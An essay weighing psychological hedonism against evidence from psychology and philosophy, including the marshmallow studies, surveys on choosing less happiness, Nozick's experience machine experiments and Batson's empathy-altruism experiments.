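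Several psychologists have proposed basic needs beyond the bodily ones. Abraham Maslow listed bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, intellectual stimulation, beauty and order, and the fulfilment of one's talents. He thought people pursue the later needs only after satisfying the earlier ones. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed competence, closeness to other people, and autonomy as psychological needs. Rigoli thinks the evidence supports adding at least social motives and curiosity to the bodily ones.

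His evidence for social motives is that young children bond with adults, help others, try to collaborate with adults, and want adults to look at things with them. This makes an innate attachment to people plausible but doesn't prove it. Adults in every culture feed and carry babies, so children everywhere could learn to value company by associating it with milk and warmth. The evidence for innate tastes is stronger because babies respond to sugar within hours of birth, before they have had much chance to learn.

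The evidence that curiosity is innate is that very young children are often drawn to new and surprising things even when they gain nothing else. Rigoli himself has doubts about calling it innate. A new toy interests a child because it is new, and the interest fades as she gets used to it, so he suggests that the toy's value may be acquired rather than fixed by biology.

This doubt seems mistaken, because a new toy is attractive at first and becomes neutral through learning, which is the reverse of how an acquired incentive develops. Food also loses value as a person eats, and nobody concludes from this that hunger is acquired. A child could be born liking new things in general without being born liking any particular toy.

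A wish to be competent would most directly explain why the students tried to reach their goal, since pressing the right key is a small display of skill. It would also explain why people finish crosswords when nobody is there to praise them. But it can't explain why the students accepted that goal, because almost any goal gives a person something to be competent at. They would presumably have worked just as hard if the labels on the two fractals had been swapped. A wish to please or cooperate with the researcher better explains why they accepted it.

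None of this refutes the view that all preferences grow out of bodily pleasure and pain. But its defenders would have to trace every step from a liking for milk to a liking for fractals, and nobody has done so. What we know of young children fits more easily with the view that the innate drives include attachment and curiosity.

### Taking over other people's ends

People also pick up goals without instructions, by watching others. Much of what they learn this way is how to get things they already want. In 1963 Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no film, and children who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. Rigoli explains that these children may not have acquired a new goal, because they may only have learned what attacking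 the doll leads to. Similarly, if Marta sees a colleague get a pay rise for working late, she learns a way to get money, which she already wanted.

Watching others get rewarded can also make a cue attractive. In a study Rigoli describes, children who had seen others get a reward after a visual cue later did more to produce the cue than children who had never encountered it. But the study didn't test whether the children still wanted the cue once the reward was worthless, so they may have been hoping for the reward.

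Rigoli thinks people can even adopt a goal just because they see someone else pursuing it. He calls this imitative incentive learning. It would explain an earlier experiment by Bandura, in which children copied an attack on a doll although nobody had rewarded the attacker. Some copying is automatic, as when people mirror each other's posture, and some is a way of making friends. Neither explains well why children copy an adult's goal later, when they are alone.

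Most of the other evidence is open to more than one interpretation. In one study, people who read about someone trying to earn money tried harder to earn some themselves, but only if they had cared about money beforehand. The reading had reminded them of a goal they already had. In another, people chose between small early rewards and larger later ones on behalf of a partner and found out after each choice what the partner preferred. Their own choices then moved towards the partner's. They may have adopted the partner's preferences, but the partner's approval could also have rewarded them for choosing that way. In a third study, people became more likely to choose a symbol after seeing someone else choose it. But the symbols led to money, so people may have thought the other person knew which one paid better.

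Rigoli considers a study of preschool children the best evidence so far. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, worked with six children aged 3 to 5. At first, giving the children a small plastic disc (or, for one child, a piece of string) for correct answers did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. The discs had never come with food or any other reward for these children, so Rigoli concludes that they wanted the discs for their own sake.

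The children might have wanted the discs only because they couldn't have them. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* describes a test of this with three preschoolers, using strings and toothpicks. An adult put the items in a cup in front of an empty chair and kept the preschooler from taking them, then did the same with another child in the chair. The items became rewards only in the second arrangement, so being refused them was not enough and another child had to be present.

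Even so, Rigoli's conclusion is too strong. A child who sees classmates receiving discs may conclude that discs signal an adult's approval, or may want to be like the classmates. In either case the disc would be a means to something social, just as the fractal may have been for the students. To rule this out, researchers would have to test whether children still work for discs when they no longer care about the approval of the people involved, which is much harder to arrange than making a rat dislike sugar. The two studies included nine children in total, so we also can't tell how common the effect is.

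Rigoli suggests that people evolved to adopt each other's goals because people who want the same things can work together to get them. This is plausible when everyone can share the result, as with a dam or a successful hunt. But preschoolers often fight over a toy that another child is holding, even when an identical one is within reach. If they have adopted the other child's goal, sharing it has led them to compete instead of cooperate.

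## People who choose what they expect to make them less happy

The miser and the students could both expect to enjoy getting what they worked for, so a hedonist can say that they wanted the enjoyment. Psychological hedonism would be harder to defend if people knowingly chose the less pleasant of two options. A hedonist can easily account for most of the everyday sacrifices in which people seem to do this.

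Suppose Marta could measure her pleasure in points. On Friday she can go to a party worth 5 points and be too tired for a hike on Saturday, or stay at home and enjoy the hike, which is worth 8. If she stays at home, she defers pleasure, giving up 5 points now for 8 later. Now suppose there is no hike, and she skips the party to sit with a sick neighbour. She expects only 1 point from this, including any satisfaction she feels afterwards, so on balance she forgoes 4 points. A person who wanted only pleasure would defer it whenever that gave them more in total, but would never knowingly forgo it on balance.

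### Waiting for the second marshmallow

The best-known experiments on delaying rewards began in the 1960s at a nursery school at Stanford University. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues left each child alone, and the child could either ring a bell to get a small treat at once or wait up to 15 minutes for the adult to return and get a better one, such as two marshmallows instead of one. In a 1970 experiment by Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen, children waited about 11 minutes on average when the treats were out of sight and about one minute when both were in view.

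A hedonist would advise waiting, so a child who rings the bell is harder to explain than one who waits, if she knows that she would enjoy two marshmallows more. She may care much less about pleasures even a few minutes away, or doubt that the adult will keep the promise. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin tested the second possibility with 28 children in *Rational Snacking* (2013). Children waited about 12 minutes if the adult had just kept a promise about art supplies, and about 3 minutes if the adult had broken it.

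The experiments became famous because the children who waited longer seemed to do better later in life. In 1990 Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported that these children scored higher on college entrance tests, but the strongest correlations came from only 35 children. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used data on more than 900 children and found that the correlation between waiting time and achievement at age 15 was half as large. It shrank by another two-thirds when they adjusted for family background, home environment and early abilities. Sperber and colleagues followed 702 people to age 26 and found that, after similar adjustments, waiting time predicted almost nothing about their adult lives. So patience at age 4 probably matters much less than people used to think. Even the original findings would only have shown that deferring pleasure leads to better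 outcomes later.

### Choosing the boring internship

Researchers can find people who forgo pleasure by asking them which option they would choose and which would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this with 2,699 Americans in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012): 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone sample, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most people answered both questions about each pair of options, but some answered only one so that the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

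One of the 13 scenarios offered two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the second paid $140,000 and allowed six. Benjamin and colleagues based other scenarios for students on a survey in which students reported important decisions they had made.

Choice and predicted happiness agreed 83 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements went in the same direction. The table gives some results for Cornell students who answered both questions and expected a difference in happiness.

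| What they chose | What they expected to make them happier | Share of students | Share with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boring internship that helps them get a job | Interesting internship that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
| Better-paid job with less sleep | Worse-paid job with more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Very selective college in an isolated town | Slightly less renowned college in a lively city | 22% | 3% |
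| Another hour with friends late at night | Going to bed | 17% | 6% |
| A friend's birthday dinner, as promised | A concert by their favourite musician | 15% | 7% |
| A free apple | A free orange | 2% | 3% |

The researchers included the fruit as a check on their method, because they expected the two answers to match when little except enjoyment mattered. The job scenario produced a weaker version of the same pattern outside Cornell. In the national sample, 7 per cent chose the higher pay while expecting to be happier with more sleep, and 1 per cent did the opposite.

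The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives, such as health, romance and fun. With these aspects held constant, a one-point difference in their own expected happiness went with a 0.46-point difference in how strongly they favoured an option. The next most important aspects were sense of purpose (0.12), control over their lives (0.08), their family's happiness (0.08) and social status (0.06). Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding all 11 aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. For the internships, though, it rose from 24 to 37 per cent. Happiness therefore seems to be the most important single thing people consider, but it explains less of their decisions about careers than about fruit.

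These figures don't prove that purpose or status caused the choices. A student who has already settled on the boring internship may rate it as more purposeful to justify her decision.

### Whether the students were only deferring pleasure

A student who takes the boring internship may expect it to lead to a job she will enjoy for years. She would then be deferring pleasure, like a child waiting for the second marshmallow. This objection is serious because about half the students in the table were asked how happy they would feel in the few minutes after choosing. But the other half were asked about their happiness with life as a whole, and both groups chose the option they expected to make them less happy 22 per cent of the time. If the students had only been deferring pleasure, the second group should have shown far fewer of these reversals. Some students in that group may still have been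 thinking of the near future, since many students explained their reversals as trading short-lived happiness for long-term goals such as a career.

Weakness of will is another possible explanation, especially for the students who stayed up late. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose. Even without these cases, considerations other than happiness still helped to predict choices.

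The reversals do not seem to be slips either. Only 7 per cent of the students said any reversals they had made were mistakes, and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. But asking people both questions may have encouraged them to answer the two differently. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when different people answered each.

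The aims that competed with happiness weren't always noble. In one scenario, people witness a hit-and-run on their way to a concert. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent would drive on although they expected to be happier if they stopped and called the police, and 7 per cent would stop although they expected to be happier at the concert. In another scenario, an artist chooses between a higher income and fame after death. Eight per cent of the students chose fame although they expected to be happier with the income, and 17 per cent chose the income although they expected to be happier with fame.

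In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. We would expect this if money had become an end for some of them, as it had for the miser. But the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have explained similar results as errors, in which people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salaries, and too little to how they will feel. On that explanation, the people who chose the money may have wanted only happiness and been bad at pursuing it.

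Later surveys have found much the same. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare lives high in happiness but low in something else, or the other way round. Most chose the happier life, but many chose health over happiness. Surveys in these two countries may understate how readily people elsewhere would give up happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97 per cent of its participants thought it ideal to be happy rather than unhappy, but that ideal levels of happiness tended to be highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

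### Nozick's experience machine

In most of these scenarios, the happier option was only somewhat happier. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a much larger difference. He asked readers to suppose that neuropsychologists had built a machine that could give them any experience they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, feeling exactly as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know that you were in the tank. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

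As an argument against psychological hedonism, it has three steps:

- If people ultimately wanted only their own pleasure, they would plug in, because the machine offers far more of it than ordinary life.
- Most people would refuse.
- So most people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure.

Nozick thought that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*, that we want to be a certain sort of person. Somebody who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind, and Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide".

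Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against a different thesis, that only pleasure is good for a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this use requires inferring what is really valuable from what most people care about. The argument above doesn't need that inference.

Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the original scenario to 79 students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. But not all of them refused for Nozick's reasons. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. In the 1974 version, people leave the tank briefly every two years to choose their next experiences, and some students said this would be depressing. These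 people may well have wanted only pleasure and doubted that the machine would provide it.

Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers debating what is good for a person count this answer as a failure to follow the instructions, because Nozick had said that everybody else could plug in too. But it is important evidence about psychological hedonism. A mother who turns down a lifetime of bliss because her son needs her seems to want something other than her own pleasure. She can't be avoiding years of guilt, because she would forget having abandoned him as soon as she was in the tank. A hedonist could still say that deciding to leave him would be too painful, but the same could be said of every sacrifice.

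### People who wake up in the machine

People may refuse the machine because they want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are "status quo bias." The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story to separate this bias from a preference for reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor who tells them that their whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug them.

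When the visitor said nothing about people's real lives, 54 per cent wanted to return to them. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent wanted to return, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did. In another version, he added that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay in the machine.

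If people refused to enter Nozick's machine only because they value reality, about as many should have wanted to leave it. The fall from 84 to 54 per cent therefore suggests that attachment to the familiar explains part of the original result. The comparison is rough, because different researchers questioned different students, and De Brigard's groups had no more than about 24 people each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead compares Nozick's scenario with the 13 per cent, which exaggerates the effect, because those students had been told that reality was a prison and may have stayed in the machine for the pleasure.

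The Monaco result is awkward for both Nozick and hedonists, because half of these students turned down a life that was real and probably more pleasant. They could have been avoiding risk, since they knew how pleasant their present life was and could only guess about Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, lists both risk aversion and status quo bias as influences on people's choices about the machine. But if the students just wanted to keep their own life, they wanted something other than pleasure. Attachment to the status quo is therefore a stronger objection to inferring that people want reality than to inferring that they want something besides pleasure.

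They may also have had good reason to keep their life. Basil Smith argued that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and that it is rational to hold on to those relationships. In a 2019 talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers described a test of this idea. He offered 140 Americans a machine whose experiences were "vastly more enjoyable and varied" than real life, and 58 per cent said that they should refuse it. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would no longer be in contact with them, and only 32 per cent of this group said that they should refuse. Real relationships, or at least the experience of continuing them, therefore seem to account for much of the resistance. Still, about a third of the second group preferred a less pleasant reality in which they would have to start over among strangers.

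### Choosing for a stranger called Boris

Weijers had earlier tried to remove the status quo altogether. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he will forget having chosen. About 55 per cent of the students said the machine would be best for Boris, whereas only 16 per cent had wanted to plug into Nozick's machine.

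Not all of that large shift is due to the status quo. According to Weijers's figures, acceptance rose by 16 percentage points when he cleaned up the wording of Nozick's scenario, by another 12 when people chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by another 12 when the stranger had already lived half his life in the machine. Only the last change directly removed the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

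In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that the majority in favor of the machine isn't evidence for hedonism. Someone who cares about both pleasure and reality can still think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs reality. Such a person would tell Boris to plug in, and would also prefer the machine to prison. So Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

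Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe flaw, but it seems less serious, because indifferent people should have split about evenly, with around 40 on each side, and only one of the 73 explained that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality in this version doesn't require giving up any pleasure. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that such "freebies" interfere with people's judgment. Someone who suspects that reality might matter would choose it for Boris, just as she would accept free insurance against something she hardly expects to happen. So Rowland's result shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show that they would give up any pleasure for it.

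The versions that test this are those in which choosing reality means a less enjoyable life. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose a real but much less enjoyable life for Boris, though they were judging what was best for him, not what they would want for themselves.

Hindriks and Douven ran an experiment that replaced the experience machine with a pill that produces the pleasure without disturbing the person's perception of the world. The share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the resistance to the machine may therefore come from a wish to stay in contact with reality, or from dislike of tanks and electrodes. But 47 per cent still refused the pill, even though it posed no obvious threat to their contact with reality or their relationships. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, and did not want, for example, to feel delighted at a funeral.

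The experiments largely undermine Nozick's suggestion that nearly everyone puts reality above pleasure. Many people would choose pleasure if they could do so without losing their family or the life they know. But in every version where one option means giving up pleasure, except the prison version, at least 32 per cent of people choose that option. Psychological hedonism is a claim about every person, so it would be false even if only some of these people meant what they said.

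### From imagined choices to real ones

People who say they would refuse a machine don't have to act on their answer, and they may describe themselves as nobler than they are. They may also not know what they would do, since, as Smith argued, survey respondents can't put themselves in the state of mind of somebody facing such a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent may judge more rationally than a frightened one. This is a reasonable defence if we want to know what is good for people, but it helps less in explaining what motivates them, because strong feelings are part of their motivation.

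*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), a later study by the team that created the job and internship scenarios, examined a real decision. It surveyed more than 500 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, rankings that help determine where they will spend the next several years. The students traded off features of the hospitals, such as prestige, quite differently in their rankings than in their predictions of how happy they would be. The gap between choice and expected happiness therefore appears in real decisions as well as imaginary ones, though choosing a hard residency can also be a way of deferring pleasure.

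Mountaineers give up comfort on a larger scale. In *Because It Is There* (1999), the economist George Loewenstein used climbers' writings to argue that pleasure poorly explains why people climb mountains. Climbers describe serious expeditions as mostly cold, exhaustion, bad food, sleeplessness and fear, with long spells of boredom when the weather keeps everyone in their tents. Even the summit can disappoint. Jon Krakauer wrote that when he reached the top of Everest in 1996, he was too tired to care.

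Loewenstein suggests several other motives. Climbers want to impress people and to prove to themselves that they are brave. They feel a need to finish what they have started, which may help explain why some carry on towards a summit when turning back would be safer. They also want to master something difficult, and some hope to find meaning in it.

The memoirs are not a fair sample of climbing, because a book about a pleasant trip would sell badly. A hedonist can also point out that an Everest expedition lasts two months, while the climber may take pleasure in the achievement for forty years. He may also have forgotten most of the misery by the time he signs up for the next one. On this account, climbing is another case of delayed gratification. The danger makes the account less convincing, since a climber who dies gets none of the later pleasure, but people who expect to survive may not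 give that risk much weight.

We could separate the two explanations by offering a climber a painless treatment that would give him a false memory of reaching the summit and convince everyone else that he had reached it. If he wanted only the later pleasure, he should accept. If he insisted on climbing the mountain, he would be giving up comfort for something the treatment could not provide.

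## Volunteers who take electric shocks in a stranger's place

Helping someone usually makes the helper feel better too, so we can't tell from the act alone whether the helper wanted to benefit the other person or to feel better. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to separate these two motives.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain Batson's method with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, a rich colleague. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank now knows she was after the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without his help. Batson similarly gave people a way to feel better without helping, and watched whether they still helped.

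He was arguing against psychological egoism, the thesis that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Psychological hedonism is a specific version of this thesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* explains. If anybody ultimately wants something for another person's sake, both theses are false.

### Elaine and the open door

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched another student, Elaine, on what they believed was closed-circuit television. They were actually watching a videotape of the researchers' accomplice. Elaine received electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task, and clearly found them very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant wondered aloud whether the student watching might take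 Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked that student to decide.

Some students would have to watch eight more trials if they refused to trade places with Elaine, while others could leave. The researchers also varied how much empathy the students felt, by which Batson means sympathy, compassion, tenderness and similar feelings for someone in need. They gave each student a questionnaire supposedly filled in by Elaine. Half the students saw values and interests much like their own, which tends to produce empathy, and the other half saw very different ones. The table shows the share of students who agreed to trade places with her.

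| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and a student can end that feeling either by taking the shocks or by walking out, which is much easier. So students who only want to relieve their own distress should volunteer less often when they can leave, and the students with low empathy did. But leaving doesn't stop Elaine's shocks, so students who want them to stop should volunteer whether or not they can leave, and nearly all the students with high empathy did.

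Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is a single person. The gap between 18 and 91 per cent is two students against ten, which is harder to attribute to chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this kind and found the same pattern in all but one. In the exception, they told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. They may still have cared about the victim, but their wish to avoid severe pain fairly easily outweighed that concern.

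### Relief that leaving would not bring

The option to leave tests hedonism only if students expect to feel better after leaving. Someone who abandoned her mother in serious distress would keep thinking about her for days. A student who sympathises with Elaine may likewise expect the memory to trouble her, while a student who feels little for Elaine expects to forget her soon. The sympathetic student would then take the shocks for her own peace of mind, and the results would be the same as those in the table.

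Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could escape the victim psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this escape to be fairly easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes Batson's explanation better than the relief explanation, at least in situations like those he studied.

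### Guilt that nobody else can see

Guilt gives a hedonist a more promising explanation. Perhaps people learn that refusing to help someone they feel sorry for is especially shameful, so they help to avoid the shame.

If volunteers help because they fear what others will think, secrecy should remove the motive. In 1986 Fultz, Batson and colleagues gave students notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. Later the students could volunteer to spend time with her. For some, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that neither Janet nor the researchers would learn of a refusal. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the objective readers did, even when a refusal would have stayed secret.

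Even when envelopes hide a refusal from other people, volunteers may help because they fear that God would punish them for refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a god who watches and punishes, and that researchers have not systematically tested whether this belief explains the results. An obvious first test would be to compare believers with atheists.

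Envelopes also can't hide a refusal from the person who makes it, so Batson and colleagues gave people excuses in three experiments published in 1988. They reasoned that if people help to avoid guilt, a good excuse gives them less reason to help, because they expect to feel less guilty.

- Some people saw that only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed to help, while others saw that five had.
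- Some could choose between earning raffle tickets for themselves and sparing someone shocks. The researchers told part of the group that most people preferred the kind of puzzle that happened to earn the tickets, so that choosing it need not look selfish.
- Some could volunteer to take another person's shocks but first had to pass a test. If most people failed the test, a volunteer could make a half-hearted attempt, fail, and blame the test.

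Only people who felt little empathy took advantage of the excuses. When they believed that most people failed the test, people with low empathy did worse on it and people with high empathy did better. The high-empathy group seem to have tried harder because they thought passing was harder, which makes sense if they wanted to spare the victim and not just to have offered.

These are clever experiments, but an excuse reduces guilt only if the person accepts it, and someone who deliberately fails a test knows that she didn't try. Batson and Shaw concede that no excuse would work for a person who automatically felt guilty whenever she failed to help. They doubt that many people are like this, because guilt is unpleasant and people usually take the chance to overlook their failings. That seems right about people in general, but those who felt most for the victim may also be the hardest on themselves.

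### The glow of helping

If a helper also looks forward to feeling proud, she should be disappointed when somebody else solves the problem first. Batson and colleagues told people that they could spare someone shocks without giving anything up. Half of them then learned that they would not get the chance after all. Some learned that the shocks had been called off by luck, and others that the shocks would go ahead. The moods of people with high empathy improved more when the victim escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped, so being the rescuer did not seem to matter to them.

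In another experiment, people named the colour of the ink in which words appeared while deciding whether to help a young woman who was raising her brother and sister after their parents' death. People name the colour more slowly when the word relates to something already on their mind. Among those with high empathy, the helpers were slower on words such as "adopt" and "tragic", but not on "proud", "praise", "guilt" or "shame". This is some evidence that they weren't helping to feel proud or to avoid guilt, but not strong evidence, because people can think about the means rather than the goal, and a person who wanted to feel proud would also have to think about the woman she was helping.

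In 1989, K. D. Smith and colleagues suggested that sympathetic people might help for a subtler pleasure, that of sharing the joy of the person they rescue. This would explain the mood results, because the rescued person is equally happy whoever rescued her. But it implies that sympathy should make no difference to whether people help if they will never hear how things turned out. Smith and colleagues found that it did, but set this result aside because a check on their method had failed. They then regrouped the participants by the feelings they reported and found the pattern they had predicted. Batson and Shaw don't place much confidence in the experiment as evidence for or against the idea.

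Batson's group ran a different test, in which people chose between hearing a second interview with a woman in need and an interview with somebody else. Experts had supposedly put the chance that her situation would be much better by then at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People who wanted to share her joy should have chosen her more often as the odds rose. Those with high empathy did not, and they were more interested in hearing from her than those with low empathy. The result is some evidence against the joy theory, although wanting news of someone is different from making a sacrifice for her.

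The most persistent critic was the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, they should lose interest in helping when something else is about to improve their mood. Schaller and Cialdini reported weak support for this in 1988, but Batson and colleagues found in two experiments that people with high empathy helped anyway. Batson and Shaw think Cialdini is probably wrong but say they may be mistaken themselves. Batson was the main participant in the debate they are reviewing.

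Many of these experiments were small. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed with 680 online participants that empathy makes people more likely to help. Hedonists and Batson already agree on this and disagree only about why it happens. Repeating the tests of escape, excuses and mood with as many participants would be more useful.

### What a stranger's pain costs

Elaine's shocks were fake, and the students made one choice each. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, used real shocks and offered money for them. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the method. The researchers randomly divided 160 adults into 80 pairs of a decider and a receiver, who never learned each other's identity. They adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold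 so that they were mildly painful for everyone. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made about 150 choices, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. Half the choices were about shocks to the decider and half about shocks to the receiver, but the decider always got the money. The deciders knew their choices would stay secret, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

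| Average price per shock | Own shocks | Stranger's shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add one | 30p | 50p |

Suppose a decider with these average prices could earn an extra £1.20 by adding three shocks (40p per shock). She would accept if the shocks were for her but refuse if they were for the stranger.

Most people would have guessed the opposite, but the result is less of a problem for hedonism than Batson's result is. Because the decisions were secret, fear of disapproval can't explain them, but guilt still could. A hedonist has to say that, measured in money, deciders expected to feel about twice as bad about shocking a stranger as about being shocked themselves. That is a lot of guilt, but it isn't absurd, because a mild shock is over in a moment and the shame of causing one may last all evening.

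Later experiments suggest that the deciders disliked profiting from someone else's pain more than they cared about the stranger. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, repeated Crockett's comparison with 63 people and also asked them to take shocks themselves to earn money for a stranger. People accepted some of these offers, but far fewer than when they got both the shocks and the money. Those who gave up the most money to spare a stranger pain were not especially willing to take shocks to earn a stranger money.

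In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) had 80 people weigh electric shocks against money they could gain or lose. When they could gain money, people chose the less painful option more often if a stranger would receive the shocks than if they would receive them themselves. This difference vanished when they chose between a larger loss and more shocks. If people simply cared more about the stranger's pain than their own, the difference should have appeared in both cases. In a second study, a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin brought the difference back for losses, and people who received it were more inclined to see the task as harming somebody. So people may have been following a rule against hurting others for profit.

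If they wanted to keep that rule for its own sake, hedonism would still be false, because upholding a rule isn't the same as feeling pleasure. Batson calls such a motive principlism and says there is no clear evidence for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he needs to rule it out before he can claim that people want others to be well off. Someone who only wants to refute hedonism doesn't need to. A desire for revenge would also refute hedonism. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that people can want an enemy to suffer, which is neither kind nor self-interested.

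### Butler's argument

Butler also had a general argument against hedonism that doesn't depend on experiments. He asked why eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone, and answered that people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of getting something depends on having wanted it, so people must want some things other than pleasure, or they would have nothing to take pleasure in. By this argument, a student feels relieved when Elaine's shocks stop because the student already wanted them to stop.

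In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reply that this argument gets the order right but draws the wrong conclusion. A hungry person wants food before she eats and feels pleasure, but she may have wanted the food because she wanted pleasure and believed that food would provide it.

Butler's premise is also too strong. Someone who passes a bakery may enjoy the smell of bread without having wanted to smell anything.

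A defender of Butler could answer that Elaine's safety, unlike the smell of bread, is pleasant only to people who care about her, and that hedonists have to explain why. They have at least two explanations. Seeing others in distress may be unpleasant from birth, as loud noises are, or a child whose parents praise her for helping may come to enjoy helping. On either explanation, the student's relief doesn't depend on already wanting Elaine to be safe. Butler's argument therefore fails as a proof, but it undermines the common argument for hedonism that people must help for the pleasure because they enjoy helping. Batson and Shaw note that getting what one wants may always be pleasant, so the pleasure can be a consequence of helping without being the goal.

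The praised child may also stop being a hedonist, as Marta did after her parents praised her for sharing. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would call her learned concern for others altruistic, though less purely altruistic than innate concern. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of 18 months will leave a new toy to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, without any reward. Their wish to help may be innate, but it could also have been learned, since most children that age have already received plenty of thanks and smiles.

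### What would refute hedonism

To refute hedonism, we would need to find someone who chooses the option she expects to be less pleasant overall, counting relief, guilt and pride. Surveys in which people say they would choose the less happy option come close, but their answers may leave out some of these feelings. Batson's experiments control for these feelings better, but mostly one at a time. A student who is free to leave may still help out of guilt, and one who has an excuse not to help may still do so for relief. Batson wrote in 2011 that no combination of the known selfish explanations could account for all his results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his research compelling but not conclusive, which seems fair.

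A better experiment would rule out all these feelings as motives at once, as the false memory would for the climber. Suppose the researchers offered each student a harmless pill that would make her forget Elaine, prevent any guilt and leave her as cheerful and proud as if she had helped. A student who believed in the pill and still chose the shocks would be giving up pleasure for Elaine's sake, or for the sake of doing what is right.

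A hedonist could reply, as about the mother who refuses the experience machine, that the thought of making such a choice is too unpleasant. But the thought would last a few seconds and the shocks much longer, so taking the shocks to avoid the thought would leave the student worse off. The hedonist could then say that people avoid whatever is most unpleasant to think about at the moment of choice, however small the benefit. This may be true, but it is no longer the claim that people want only pleasure. The student finds the thought of the pill unpleasant because it would leave Elaine in the chair, as a critic of hedonism would expect of someone who cares about Elaine. Mill faced the same problem when he made virtue a part of happiness.

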